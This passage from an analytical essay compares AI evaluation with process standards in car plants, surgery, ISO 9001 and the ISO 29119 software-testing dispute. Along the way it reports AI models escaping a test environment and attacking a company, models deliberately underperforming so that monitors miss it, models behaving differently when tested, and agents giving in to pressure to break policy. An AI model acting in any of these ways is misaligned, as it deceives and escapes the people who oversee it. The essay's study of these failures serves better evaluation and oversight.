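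AI evaluators also face frequent model changes. When models began to benefit from much larger token budgets, evaluators who knew only how to run a script had no reason to question its token cap. Someone who had chosen the tasks, read the logs and checked the grader was better able to notice that the test was cutting models off. This is a reason to let some staff build tests from start to finish, even if most testing uses a shared procedure. Evaluators also need a way to pass on what those staff find, which Uddevalla took three years to develop.

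### Process management and new ideas

Mary Benner and Michael Tushman studied process management in firms that, unlike car plants, have to invent new products as well as make known ones. Their paper, *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002), followed paint and photography firms over 20 years. Process management means documenting routines, following them and reducing variation, and they measured it by the number of ISO 9000 certificates a firm held. They then checked how far each patent drew on knowledge the firm had already used in earlier patents.

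Knowledge at Wharton, a magazine of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, summarises the results for 1980 to 1999. As photography firms gained certificates, they produced significantly fewer patents based entirely on knowledge that was new to them. Patents based on some familiar knowledge, up to nearly 40%, also became less common relative to those based on at least 80% familiar knowledge. The effect was similar but weaker among paint firms. Photography was moving from film to digital technology at the time, while paint makers were mostly trying to cut costs and reduce solvents.

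The study can't rule out that firms with fewer new ideas were more likely to seek certificates. Patents are also an imperfect record of invention. Still, the mechanism is plausible. Benner explains that a company that manages patenting by results will probably count patents, because it can't easily measure how original each one is. It may then get more patents, each less important. Her later study of photography, *Dynamic or static capabilities?*, found that more process management dampened firms' response to the change in technology.

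A similar substitution could happen in AI safety. A laboratory can easily count completed tests, but not the dangers it failed to imagine. Yu and colleagues found hardly any safety benchmarks that tested for unpredicted behaviour. A mandatory suite might make such work even rarer by taking up the time of the people who could do it. There is no direct evidence of this yet, and a standard suite could have the opposite effect if it freed those people from building routine tests. Benner and Tushman advise companies to use process management for established work and keep it out of the units that explore.

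### What ISO 9001 certificates go with

Firms that adopt process standards can still do well in other respects. ISO 9001 sets out the requirements for certification in the ISO 9000 family of standards. An outside auditor checks that a company has documented its processes and follows them, but doesn't certify that the product is good.

David Levine and Michael Toffel examined a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies in 2010. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far more likely to survive than similar companies that did not. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, workforces and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs didn't.

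Matching makes the two groups alike only in ways the researchers could observe, so some of the advantage may come from better managers, who would be more likely to adopt a standard. But the results are evidence against the view that documenting routine work mainly harms a company or its employees.

These findings are also compatible with the results on patents, because a certificate might help a company win customers and reduce mistakes this year while making it slower to explore a technology that it will need in ten years. In *Exploitation, exploration, and process management*, Benner and Tushman (2003) similarly argue that process management benefits organisations in stable conditions but conflicts with anything beyond incremental change.

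For AI evaluation, ISO 9001 is a precedent for requiring good records without prescribing one test. But under such a standard, an evaluator could document a test whose answer key is wrong, follow it perfectly for years and pass every audit of the process.

### Surgical checklists in trials and under a mandate

Surgical checklists have been studied both where a research team introduced them and where a government required them. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals worldwide. Its items include confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation before the first incision, and counting the instruments and sponges before the patient leaves the room. The researchers compared about 3,700 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with about 4,000 treated after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the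 share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

The Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals for three months before and three months after each one adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both changes could be due to chance.

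The Ontario study was large, so its null result is more informative than most. Its 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues observed.

The results may differ for several reasons. The study of eight hospitals had no control group, so other improvements during the study could account for some of the effect. Ontario's hospitals may already have been doing most of what the checklist asks. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, suggested that staff in Ontario often weren't really using it, even though hospitals reported compliance above 90%. A Norwegian trial published in 2015 introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order and found that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The checklist is therefore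 unlikely to be useless, and its results more likely depend on how a hospital introduces it.

A body that mandates a procedure can usually verify only that somebody ticked the boxes. AISI's standard, for example, requires developers to read their logs carefully, but AISI can't check that they do, only that they submit a log with a new test. To learn whether such a rule works, researchers should count the faults that evaluators find before and after it takes effect, as Urbach and colleagues counted complications.

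### Four tests for applying these findings to AI

Which of these findings apply to AI evaluation depends partly on how stable the task is, how quickly feedback comes, whether the people who run the procedure can change it, and whether the product changes between runs.

| Setting | Stable task | Quick feedback | Users can change the procedure | Product changes between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUMMI | Yes, between new car models | Yes, often within a minute | Yes, if other teams agree | Very little |
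| Uddevalla | Yes, between new car models | Yes, within hours | Yes, team by team | Very little |
| Research in photography firms | No | No, it can take years | Varies by firm | Yes |
| ISO 9001 adopters | Varies by firm | Varies by firm | Yes, each firm writes its own | Varies by firm |
| Surgical checklist | Mostly | Partly: a missing sponge shows at once, an infection days later | To some extent | Yes, every patient differs |
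| AI: running a test and recording it | Mostly | Yes | Yes, with open software | Little that matters |
| AI: judging how dangerous a model is | No | Rarely | Depends on who owns the standard | Yes |

The mechanical tasks in AI evaluation, such as recording a model's version, saving logs in a common format and checking that a custom tool works, resemble the work at the NUMMI car plant. They change slowly, and mistakes usually show up within hours. The people who do these tasks can also improve them, as contributors to AISI's Inspect software have shown. Detailed standards should work well here, at least if evaluators can report faults without being punished.

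Judging whether a model is dangerous is closer to research in a photography firm. The threats change as models improve, and reliable feedback may never arrive. If a test shows that a model could help someone build a weapon, the developer adds safeguards, and nobody finds out what would have happened without them. If a model passes and no disaster follows, the test may have been right, or nobody may have tried to misuse the model. Evaluators cannot count rare catastrophes the way a hospital counts infections. NUMMI's method of improving a standard depends on seeing quickly whether a change worked, so it is poorly suited to judging danger.

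A worker at the NUMMI car plant who saw a defect could usually assume that something had gone wrong in the process, because the car's design was the same as an hour before. When an AI model's score changes, evaluators have to ask whether the model or the test is responsible. A fixed procedure is therefore more valuable in AI evaluation than in a factory, because it rules out a change in the test. It also goes out of date sooner, because the models being tested keep changing.

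### Stopping at the first fault

Writers on lean production, a set of methods derived from Toyota's, have tried to apply the principle of *jidoka* to AI. *Jidoka* is Toyota's term for stopping at the first abnormality. It goes back to an automatic loom built by Sakichi Toyoda, which stopped when a thread broke so that it didn't weave faulty cloth. *When AI goes rogue, and what Jidoka teaches us* (Bernhard, Olivencia and Reke, 2026) responds to the incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

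Sandrine Olivencia proposes the same for AI agents. The evaluator first states which tools and systems an agent may use. An independent monitor stops the run if the agent tries to leave its test environment or obtain a password it shouldn't have. Engineers then work out why the agent did so and revise the standard before they continue. Fabrice Bernhard adds that laboratories should have several layers of containment, as biologists do with dangerous viruses. Their magazine column has no data, but this part passes the four tests fairly well. A forbidden network connection is easy to define and detect, and engineers can change the rule the same day. But in several of the 2026 incidents, months passed before the company noticed.

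Toyota's managers worried that American workers would stop the line just to get a rest. The corresponding worry with AI is false alarms. In the roughly 141,000 runs that Anthropic reviewed, a monitor that wrongly stopped 1% of harmless runs would have interrupted about 1,400 of them to catch six real cases. That many false alarms is tolerable if each one pauses a single run, but not if it halts the whole programme, so the rule for halting the programme has to be narrower than the rule for stopping one agent.

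Stopping work when an abnormality appears helps much less with measurement. A broken thread on a loom can be detected, but when a model deliberately does badly on a dangerous task, the run looks like an ordinary failure and doesn't trigger a stop.

### When the product responds to the inspection

In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test. The software used clues such as a steering wheel that never turned, and switched on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Nearly all the research on factories assumes that a car doesn't respond to being inspected, which was not true of these cars.

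The official test was highly reproducible, so any laboratory that repeated it would have passed the cars again. Its fixed conditions also allowed the software to recognise it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy between laboratory and road results by putting portable equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, and investigators could eventually find it. A language model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and no single piece of code would show that it had. The closest equivalent to driving a car on the road is monitoring how people use a model after its release. This gives evaluators results from real conditions, but only once people are already using the model.

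## The dispute over standards for software testing

Software testing resembles AI evaluation more than car assembly or surgery does, because software testers also choose tasks, run a program in a controlled environment and decide whether it behaved correctly. In 2014 some of the best-known testers tried to stop an international standard for their work. They failed, and ISO has since extended the standard to AI systems.

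### Royce, Parnas and Clements, and the maturity model

In 1970 Winston Royce, who had managed software for spacecraft missions, drew software development as a sequence that ran from requirements through design and coding to testing. He warned that the sequence as drawn was "risky and invites failure", but later writers named it the waterfall model, and many took it for his recommendation. A team following it would see how much time and memory the program really used only in testing, when a bad result could send the team back to the design and double the cost. Royce advised building a small trial version first to learn this while changes were still cheap. He also demanded a great deal of documentation, so he did not object to written procedures.

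David Parnas and Paul Clements argued in *A Rational Design Process* (1986) that nobody designs software by deriving each step from the one before. Customers don't know exactly what they want, and some of what designers learn while building forces them to revise earlier decisions. Parnas and Clements still recommended staying close to the ideal sequence and writing the final documents as if the team had followed it, much as mathematicians publish a proof without the false starts. Such documents explain the finished design well, but they don't record how the team reached it. A manager who read them as a history of the project, and required the next team to work that way, would be requiring a process that the first team had not followed.

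The Capability Maturity Model, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, rates software organisations on five levels according to how well they define and manage their processes. James Bach, a software tester, objected in 1994 that it rested on its designers' experience and had little theory or evidence behind it. He thought that new problems are solved by skilled people who work out what to do when the process doesn't cover them, and that the model left those people out. He also thought companies would pursue a higher level instead of better software. He pointed out that successful commercial software companies would have been rated at the bottom. Their success shows that a firm can do well without a high rating, but a better process might still have helped them.

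### What ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 prescribes

ISO began work on a testing standard in 2007 with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE. The first three parts of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 appeared in 2013 and replaced several older American and British standards. Part 2 describes testing as eight processes on three levels, according to the draft of its second edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2020). Part 3 covers the documents that go with these processes.

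| Level | Processes | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Setting general rules for testing | Test policy, organisation-wide practices |
| The project | Planning; monitoring and control; completion | Test plan, status reports, completion report |
| The tests themselves | Design; environment and data; execution; incident reporting | Test cases, scripts, readiness reports, execution log, incident reports |

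A team testing a bank's payment software would start with a plan that ranks the risks, such as charging a customer twice. It would use the plan to derive test cases, each with starting conditions, inputs and an expected result. It would then confirm that the test environment was ready, run the cases, log what happened and report anything unexpected.

To claim conformance, an organisation must meet the requirements in Parts 2, 3 and 4. If it has good reasons to skip some, it can claim "tailored conformance" by describing and justifying its changes and getting them agreed. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2022), the current Part 1, gives the example of agile teams, which build software in short cycles. Adler and Borys found this kind of flexibility in enabling procedures. The series also recognises exploratory testing, in which testers use what they have just learned to devise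 the next test.

### Consensus among whom?

The campaign against the standard grew out of a conference talk in August 2014 by James Christie, a testing consultant and former auditor. The International Society for Software Testing then started a petition for ISO to withdraw the standard. Most of the leading opponents belonged to the context-driven school, which holds that the right way to test depends on the project.

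In *How Not to Standardize Testing (ISO 29119)*, Bach (2014) recalls a management class in which his group had to reach a consensus. He wouldn't agree, so the others tired of arguing and declared one without him. He accuses the ISO 29119 working group of doing the same to context-driven testers. In a comment on the post, Christie quotes ISO's definition of consensus, which requires the absence of "sustained opposition" from any important part of the concerned interests. Christie thinks the working group could claim consensus only by treating its opponents as unimportant.

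Stuart Reid, who convened the working group, replied that Jon Hagar, the editor of the series, supported the context-driven approach and had made sure that the group considered it. Andrew Banks, who sat on the British panel that followed the group's work, suggests in *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections* that the opponents should have taken their complaints to their national standards bodies.

ISO's definition also allows for consensus without unanimity, and publication requires approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. But the vote doesn't show how many testers agree. The committee members are mostly volunteers who can spare the time, often because an employer supports them. Cem Kaner, a lawyer and professor of software engineering, contributed to IEEE standards for years and left the organisation around 2010 in protest at how it produced them.

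The consensus rule did constrain the working group. Its members couldn't agree on including static testing, which examines software without running it, so they left it out of Part 2. Testers who thought the project was a mistake had no comparable veto, because anyone who joined the group had more or less accepted that there should be a standard.

### Documents in place of testing

Christie's main complaint about the standard's content, quoted in InfoQ's *Reaction to Proposed Software Testing Standard*, is that it demands heavy documentation in advance, most of which is wasted and distracts from useful preparation. Michael Bolton, a tester who teaches with Bach, makes the same point in DevelopSense's *Frequently-Asked Questions About the 29119 Controversy*, where he says that someone who tests medical devices has limited time each day and that he would prefer them to spend it investigating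 the device.

Banks didn't understand this argument, since in his view any formal test needs a specification, test cases and recorded results. He and Christie seem to have different documents in mind. A record of what a tester did and saw is hard to do without, but a detailed plan written before anyone has used the software is easier to criticise, for the reasons Parnas and Clements gave. Annie Rydholm, a tester, commented on Bach's post that a customer once asked her for a test plan. She wrote it to the older IEEE standard and found that the customer didn't care about it, because they wanted help with the testing.

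In reply, Reid's side pointed out that Part 3 includes sample documents for agile projects that are much shorter than the traditional ones, and that an organisation can tailor the rest. The amount of paperwork the standard creates therefore depends on whether managers and auditors accept a short document when a long template is available.

### Courts, contracts and auditors

In his 2013 slides, *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 The New International Software Testing Standards*, Reid had described standards as guidelines that are not compulsory unless a person or organisation mandates them. The opponents' legal argument concerns cases where standards are mandated.

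In Context-Driven Testing's *Please sign the Petition to Stop ISO 29119*, Kaner explains how the standard could affect a malpractice suit. Suppose a consultant gives a company bad advice on testing, the company releases faulty software and its customers lose money. The company and its customers sue the consultant for malpractice. A court would have to decide whether the consultant counts as a professional, and whether the advice met the ordinary expectations of competence in that profession. An ISO standard makes testing look more like a licensed profession, and it gives a judge a convenient account of what competent testers do. A consultant who had departed from the standard could call an expert to testify that it is wrong, but Kaner thinks the expert might be entirely right and still fail to persuade a jury.

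The standard may affect companies through contracts before it affects them through the courts. Christie expected buyers and their lawyers to require compliance, so that companies would adopt the standard to win business whether or not they thought it was good. Bolton adds that a voluntary standard becomes mandatory in effect once a regulation refers to it. On the cover of the 2020 draft, ISO asks reviewers to bear in mind that national regulations may one day refer to the text. The EU's AI Act refers to standards in this way, giving companies that follow a cited standard a presumption of conformity.

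Banks replied that the standards that 29119 replaced had existed for many years without becoming mandatory. A reader of Bolton's page said that in 16 years no auditor or customer had asked them why they hadn't followed a testing standard. Bolton asked how much of that time they had spent in banks, government or drug companies, where standards matter more. Neither Bolton nor the reader had data, and Kaner cited no case in which a court had held a tester to a testing standard. His prediction is a reasonable inference from the general law of negligence, but nobody in the dispute showed how often it comes true.

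### Who earns money from the standard

Christie had introduced his audience to the economists' term rent-seeking, which means using political power to gain wealth without creating any. In a post on DevelopSense, Bolton applies it to people who use standards to create a market for consulting, training and certification.

The petition claimed that big business was behind the standard. Reid replied that its seven editors came from a government department, a charity, two small consultancies, a medium-sized consultancy and a university, and that one was semi-retired. He also denied any link with the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), whose certificates many employers ask testers to hold.

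Bolton replied on DevelopSense that even a handful of small consultancies could have a conflict of interest if they helped to write a long, paywalled standard and then sold help with following it. He looked up the group's nine core members and concluded that six appeared to be connected with consultancies. The editor at the charity had just left a consultancy. Reid's employer offered to help companies switch to 29119, and Reid was a past president of the ISTQB. One of the editors, Anne Mette Hass, had written that the standard was based on the ISTQB's syllabuses. Hass replied to Bolton that nobody had set out to harm anyone, and asked what he was afraid of.

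On this evidence, Reid's denial of any link looks wrong, at least if taken literally. But the affiliations don't show that the standard is bad. People who know enough about testing to write a standard usually earn their living from it, and so do the standard's opponents. Banks accused these opponents of protecting their own interests. Bolton conceded that he might profit greatly from the standard by teaching companies to test well while satisfying it.

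### What happened after 2014

ISO didn't withdraw the standard. Razor, a software company, reported on its blog that eBay had formally rejected it, but there is little sign that other large companies publicly did the same. Even the petition's critics were unenthusiastic about the standard itself. Professional Tester's *Book burners threaten (old) new testing standard* (2014) attacked the campaign in its headline, but said that too many committees had probably damaged the standard and that it might be obsolete before it was published. The article seems to have overlooked that the first three parts had been published almost a year earlier.

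Later, *ISO/IEC/IEEE NP 29119-2 Software and systems engineering*, a proposal from the British standards body BSI to revise Part 2, stated that many organisations had adopted the standard and that industry used it widely, but gave no figures. National bodies had reviewed the standard and voted to keep it, with some improvements. There seems to be no published study of whether companies that adopted 29119 found more faults, spent more on paperwork or lost fewer lawsuits.

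The working group made some changes, following users' feedback about wording and procedure. The second edition dropped "test conditions", a concept that the first edition used to derive test cases, because users had trouble with it. The group also removed another concept from Part 1 because it was too complex. ISO/IEC (2021) also published a report on using the series in agile projects, which addresses one of the petitioners' complaints. The revisions did not address whether testing should have a process standard at all, and the feedback presumably did not come from people who had refused to use the standard.

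### Checking and testing

Bach and Bolton's most useful contribution to the dispute is the distinction between checking and testing in *Testing and Checking Refined* (2013). Checking means applying a fixed rule to a particular observation. If a customer pays £60 from an account holding £100, a program can check that the balance is now £40. Testing means learning about a product by exploring and experimenting with it. A person making the same payment might notice that the balance is right but the receipt has another customer's name on it. The program had no rule for checking the name because nobody had imagined it could be wrong.

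In this account, checking is part of testing, since someone has to decide what is worth checking and what a failure means. Bolton complains that 29119 doesn't distinguish checking from testing. The 2020 draft includes an expected result in every test case and defines a test result by whether the actual outcome matched it, which is checking. It also defines exploratory testing, so the standard has a place for both activities, though most of its documents are easier to fill in for checks.

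The distinction between following a script and using judgement is less sharp than it sounds when a person runs the script. A tester following a written script can still notice and report a wrong name on a receipt, which a program that only compares two numbers can't do.

### Experiments on exploratory testing

Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius compared the two ways of working in *Defect Detection Efficiency* (2007). They had 79 advanced software engineering students test jEdit, an open-source text editor that contained real faults and others planted for the experiment. Each student did two 90-minute sessions on different features, one with test cases they had designed beforehand and one without any.

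The students found about 7.0 faults per session when exploring and 6.4 with test cases, a difference that could be due to chance. The faults found the two ways were similar in type, severity and difficulty. However, students submitted significantly more false reports with test cases. These reports described no real fault, repeated an earlier report or made no sense.

The sessions don't include the roughly seven hours that each student spent designing test cases. If that time is counted, the students found nearly five faults per hour by exploring and fewer than one per hour with test cases. This comparison puts test cases at a disadvantage, because a team can reuse them on the next version with little extra work, and the experiment didn't include a next version.

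Itkonen and Mäntylä (2014) repeated the study with 51 students. Again, the students found similar numbers of faults with both methods, exploring took less preparation, and test cases led to more false reports. Wasif Afzal and colleagues (2015) found a much larger difference with 46 students and 24 professionals. Those who explored found about eight faults each, compared with about two for those who used test cases. But in this experiment the test-case group had to design its test cases within the same 90 minutes, so it had far less time to look for faults.

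These results support the critics only in that writing the tests down first doesn't seem to help people find more faults in a single short session. They don't support the stronger claim that exploring finds different or more serious faults, at least in the original study. Nor are they a test of 29119, which permits both methods. A text editor is also easy to explore, because most people know how one should behave. Itkonen and Mäntylä acknowledge that test cases have other advantages, mainly for managing and controlling work in large organisations.

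### What repeated checks are good for

Bach compares hunting for bugs to searching a minefield, where someone who walks the same path every time won't find many mines. But he also lists good reasons to repeat a test. The product may have changed, the test may take so few resources that it's worth running even if it finds little, or the tester may want to compare performance under the same conditions.

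Automated regression tests recheck existing behaviour on a scale that no team of people could. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google was running about 150 million tests a day. Of 5.5 million tests in the study period, only about 63,000, or roughly 1%, ever failed. By Bach's minefield argument, this is a poor way to search for new bugs. But it lets developers find out that they have broken something while they still remember what they changed, so they can alter old code with less fear. Critics such as Bach and Bolton accept this use of automation but object to companies that treat it as the whole of testing.

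The critics accept standards in some other areas. Bolton welcomes them for screws, power supplies and disk drives, and in another DevelopSense post he adds communication protocols, since things that have to fit together need an agreed interface. By the same reasoning, he would not object to a common file format for AI test logs.

### Applying the series to AI systems

The series now has many more parts, and *About ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119*, also on Banks's website, lists a Part 11 on AI-based systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2) is a newer and more ambitious technical specification, meant to apply 29119 to AI. It was published in November 2025 and costs 159 Swiss francs. Testers first identify the risks of an AI system and of how it was built, then use those risks to choose test methods. Where 29119 already covers a method, the specification explains how to use it on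 AI.

In the introduction to the final draft, ISO/IEC states that testers can apply the concepts in Part 1 of the older 29119 series, and meet the documentation requirements in Part 3, for any AI system. Companion specifications cover red-teaming and generative AI that takes text prompts and returns text. The draft is a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects where the methods are still developing, so it has less standing than a full international standard.

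The concept of an expected result in 29119 fits dangerous-capability tests badly. The 2020 draft defines it as the behaviour that testers predict from a specification or another source. A bank decides how its payment software should behave, and any other behaviour is a fault. In the hacking test, the institute knows the right answer, but nobody has specified whether the model should be able to find it. The institute runs the test to learn whether it can. A model's failure is therefore not a defect to report, and its success may be bad news. Tests of whether a model obeys safety rules fit the definition better, because testers can compare the behaviour with the developer's written specification.

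### Which objections carry over to AI

The objection about consensus is stronger for AI. Software testers had decades of practice to argue about in 2014, while several common methods for testing language models are only a few years old. A vote among national bodies could again leave out the people who disagree most. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has handled this better in one respect, by publishing lists of open questions alongside its recommended practices.

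Kaner's legal argument also applies to AI evaluation, and it matters more where the law itself gives weight to a standard. The specification for AI doesn't have that legal status merely because ISO published it, but a contract could require compliance with it at any time.

In *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), SGS calls the new standards "groundbreaking" and expects them to become a cornerstone for organizations that want trustworthy AI. SGS is a testing and certification company, so it stands to gain if customers agree. As with 29119, this commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence that the procedures work, but it does not show that they are ineffective.

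The complaint about paperwork is weaker in AI evaluation. A harness such as Inspect records every prompt and response automatically, so evaluators don't have to write most of the execution log themselves. Having too few records has also caused them problems. The three institutes that got different scores on the same maths problems could explain the gap only because they compared code and logs. Christie's point still holds for plans written before anyone has watched a model attempt the tasks. Royce's trial version is a good remedy for that, and the Network's small exploration set serves the same purpose.

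The argument for exploratory testing over scripted testing applies only partly to AI evaluation, because AI evaluators often need to measure something. Suppose one tester gets past model A's safeguards in 10 minutes and another needs 40 minutes for model B. Model B may be safer, or the second tester may be less inventive. The two sessions have revealed two faults that the developers can fix, but they give no failure rate and little basis for comparing the models. A company that tests payment software seldom needs such a comparison, but AI evaluators often do, and a fixed set of tasks gives them one.

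They also need someone to look for what the fixed tasks leave out. A benchmark with a target for every input is checking in Bach and Bolton's sense. People found many of the flaws in such benchmarks by testing, as when OpenAI's engineers read the tasks that a strong model kept failing. Bach and Bolton assumed that only people could do this part. But Petri, the automated tool that Chen and colleagues used to test their trained models in conversation, chooses each step based on the last answer. This is close to the 2020 draft's definition of exploratory testing, although that definition was written with human testers in mind. It is less clear whether Petri can detect the equivalent of the wrong name on the receipt, since its grader still has to be told what to look for.

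Regression testing needs the most care when applied to AI. The 2020 draft defines it as a search for new failures in the unmodified parts of a product. Software engineers can often tell which parts a change could have affected and run only the tests for those. Training can change a model's behaviour almost anywhere, so a developer who retrains a model to refuse more requests about weapons can't assume that its answers about medicine have stayed the same. The regression suite has to cover much more than the intended change, and some of the damage will still be in behaviour that no test covers.

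## How a standard can be checked and revised

Every test leaves something out, so people who rely on a standard need a way to find out when one of its assumptions has failed. As a first step, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Declare and Justify* that a developer who uses evaluations to argue that a model is safe should have to publish the assumptions behind them and justify each one. Outside experts would then review the justifications.

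### The assumptions a developer would declare

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, name three assumptions for a model that already exists. They consider whether anyone could justify each one when people misuse the model and when the model causes harm on its own:

| Assumption | Misuse by people | Harm by a model acting on its own |
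|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant threat | Possibly, with help from experts, but hard if the attacker is a state | Much harder, because a model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one | Possibly, if evaluators understand the threat as well as attackers do | Unclear how, because a model may succeed by an inhuman route |
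| Evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities | Possibly, if evaluators get more access than attackers | Unclear how, because a model may deliberately underperform |

The assumption about proxy tasks is that a model that fails the proxy is not dangerous. A model that did badly on the written questions but still helped novices a great deal would refute it. In the biology trial, models with high scores gave novices little measurable help. This doesn't refute the assumption, which is only about models that fail the proxy.

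Developers also use tests to predict whether their next model will be dangerous. They look for precursors, which are abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. For instance, a model can probably write basic programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind such predictions. Three are versions of those in the table, with more uncertainty because the model doesn't exist yet. The other four are that the dangerous ability can't appear without the precursor, that testers will have time to notice the precursor first, that they track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate. Of these four, Barnett and Thiergart consider only the tracking feasible, especially if developers have to report honestly.

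They want regulators to halt work on a high-risk system unless its assumptions hold with very high probability. Since they think nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, this would in effect ban such systems until the science improves. The rule is still only a proposal, as is the option of adopting the list without it. Under that option, a weak justification would limit what a developer may claim about a model, but not whether it may build one.

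### One entry worked through

An entry in the list is most useful if it includes the observation that would prove it wrong. An institute might write this one about the token limit in the invented hacking test:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumption | A limit above 2.5 million tokens per attempt would not raise a model's score by more than 5 points |
| Evidence | In the international joint exercise, doubling the limit to 5 million added almost no successes for two open models |
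| Refuting observation | A leading model gains more than 5 points on the same 40 tasks when it may use 50 million tokens |
| Next review | 1 June 2027, or the next release of a leading model if that comes first |
| If the assumption fails | Present old scores as lower bounds and raise the limit |

The first two rows together show that the evidence is thin, because it covers two models and a single doubling. AISI has since found that larger limits began to matter with models released from November 2025. An institute that reviewed the entry at every major release could have noticed this with the first of those models, while one that reviewed it once a year might have trusted the limit for months longer.

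The check is affordable, at about $2,000 for five attempts at each of 40 tasks, based on the average price AISI paid for runs with 50 million tokens. However, the check would sometimes raise a false alarm. If the model always solves ten of the tasks, has a one-in-five chance of solving each of another twenty, and never solves the last ten, the difference in success rate between two identical sets of runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. Chance alone would then produce a rise of more than 5 points about 4% of the time.

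An entry on whether written questions are a good proxy for laboratory help would be much harder to check, because checking it would take another trial with novices. Such an entry should also name who will pay for the review, since a review date achieves little without funding.

### Ways to revise a procedure and what they cost

Declared assumptions help only if evaluators can change the procedure when one fails. Several devices make this easier, and some have more evidence behind them than others:

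| Device | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Version numbers | Each new version leaves fewer comparable scores | METR uses them for its time horizons |
| Running the old and new procedures on the same models | Two tests instead of one, and old models must stay available | METR did this when it changed its tasks and software |
| Expiry dates | Evaluators may have no replacement ready, or renew without looking | Only proposed, as far as AI tests go |
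| Hidden test sets | Outsiders can't look for faults | Chen and colleagues tested them in safety training |
| A required range of procedures | More software to build and debug | Simulations from animal studies and small exercises in AI |
| Reading transcripts | Skilled people's time | Researchers have found serious faults this way in several benchmarks |
| Time for unscripted probing | It gives no failure rate | Evaluators do it, but nobody seems to have tested how much is enough |

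A version number should cover the harness and the grader as well as the tasks, since a change to any of them can affect the score. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, publishes corrections to its reports and plans to keep a dated log of changes to its practices.

The number of models that evaluators need to run through both procedures depends on how much the effect of the change varies between them. Suppose the shift in score has a standard deviation of 5 points across models. Testing five models then gives an estimate of the average shift with a standard error of 2.2 points, and testing twenty reduces that to 1.1. The estimated average is adequate for joining two parts of a long trend, but much less so for converting one old model's score, because that model's own shift could easily differ from the average by 5 points.

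A procedure with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it. If SWE-bench Verified had expired after twelve months, OpenAI would have had to review it in August 2025, the month it used the benchmark to assess GPT-5. The review would have helped only if it had been as thorough as the audit OpenAI published six months later, which an expiry date cannot guarantee.

SecureBio keeps some tasks private from everyone outside the organisation and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the tasks it shares. When it runs its other private tests for developers, it withholds the solutions and gives them only summary scores, so that they can't train a model to pass particular tasks. This also makes it harder for a developer to point out a mistake in the answer key. An evaluator could partly make up for this by letting a second evaluator inspect the tasks in confidence.

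Using different procedures reduces measurement error if their faults are independent. A standard could therefore require evaluators to report scores from two harnesses built by teams that share no code. When the scores disagree, someone has to find out why. This takes time, but it is how the three institutes in the 2024 pilot found the fault in Singapore's maths test.

Unscripted probing is the AI equivalent of exploratory testing. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, employees trained in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics questioned the model themselves as well as running fixed benchmarks. They found that it gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both harmless and dangerous uses, although people still had to supply judgement. Without its outer safeguards, its answers occasionally included potentially hazardous information, such as analysis of how mutations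 might affect a virus's pandemic potential. A multiple-choice test would miss information that a model adds without being asked. Because probing produces no score, a manager short of time will be tempted to cut it, which is a reason for a standard to reserve part of the budget for it, perhaps a tenth.

### Reading transcripts

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, measured how much reading transcripts can change a score. They examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database and must follow company policy. They scored each of 13 models by the share of tasks it got right on all five attempts.

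Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that hardly any model solved and that better models failed relatively often. Language models then judged from the transcripts whether each answer should have passed, without seeing the official mark, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing all 25 raised the models' average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

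A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks is 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is 10, so the models had almost never solved the faulty tasks reliably. This would be expected if the tasks had wrong answer keys, but the search also started from tasks that models failed, so it was poorly suited to finding tasks that accept wrong answers. The manual check makes it less likely that the researchers removed tasks merely for being hard. They later learned that another team had already found many of the same problems.

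Transcripts can also distinguish models with similar scores. On 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their scores were about equal.

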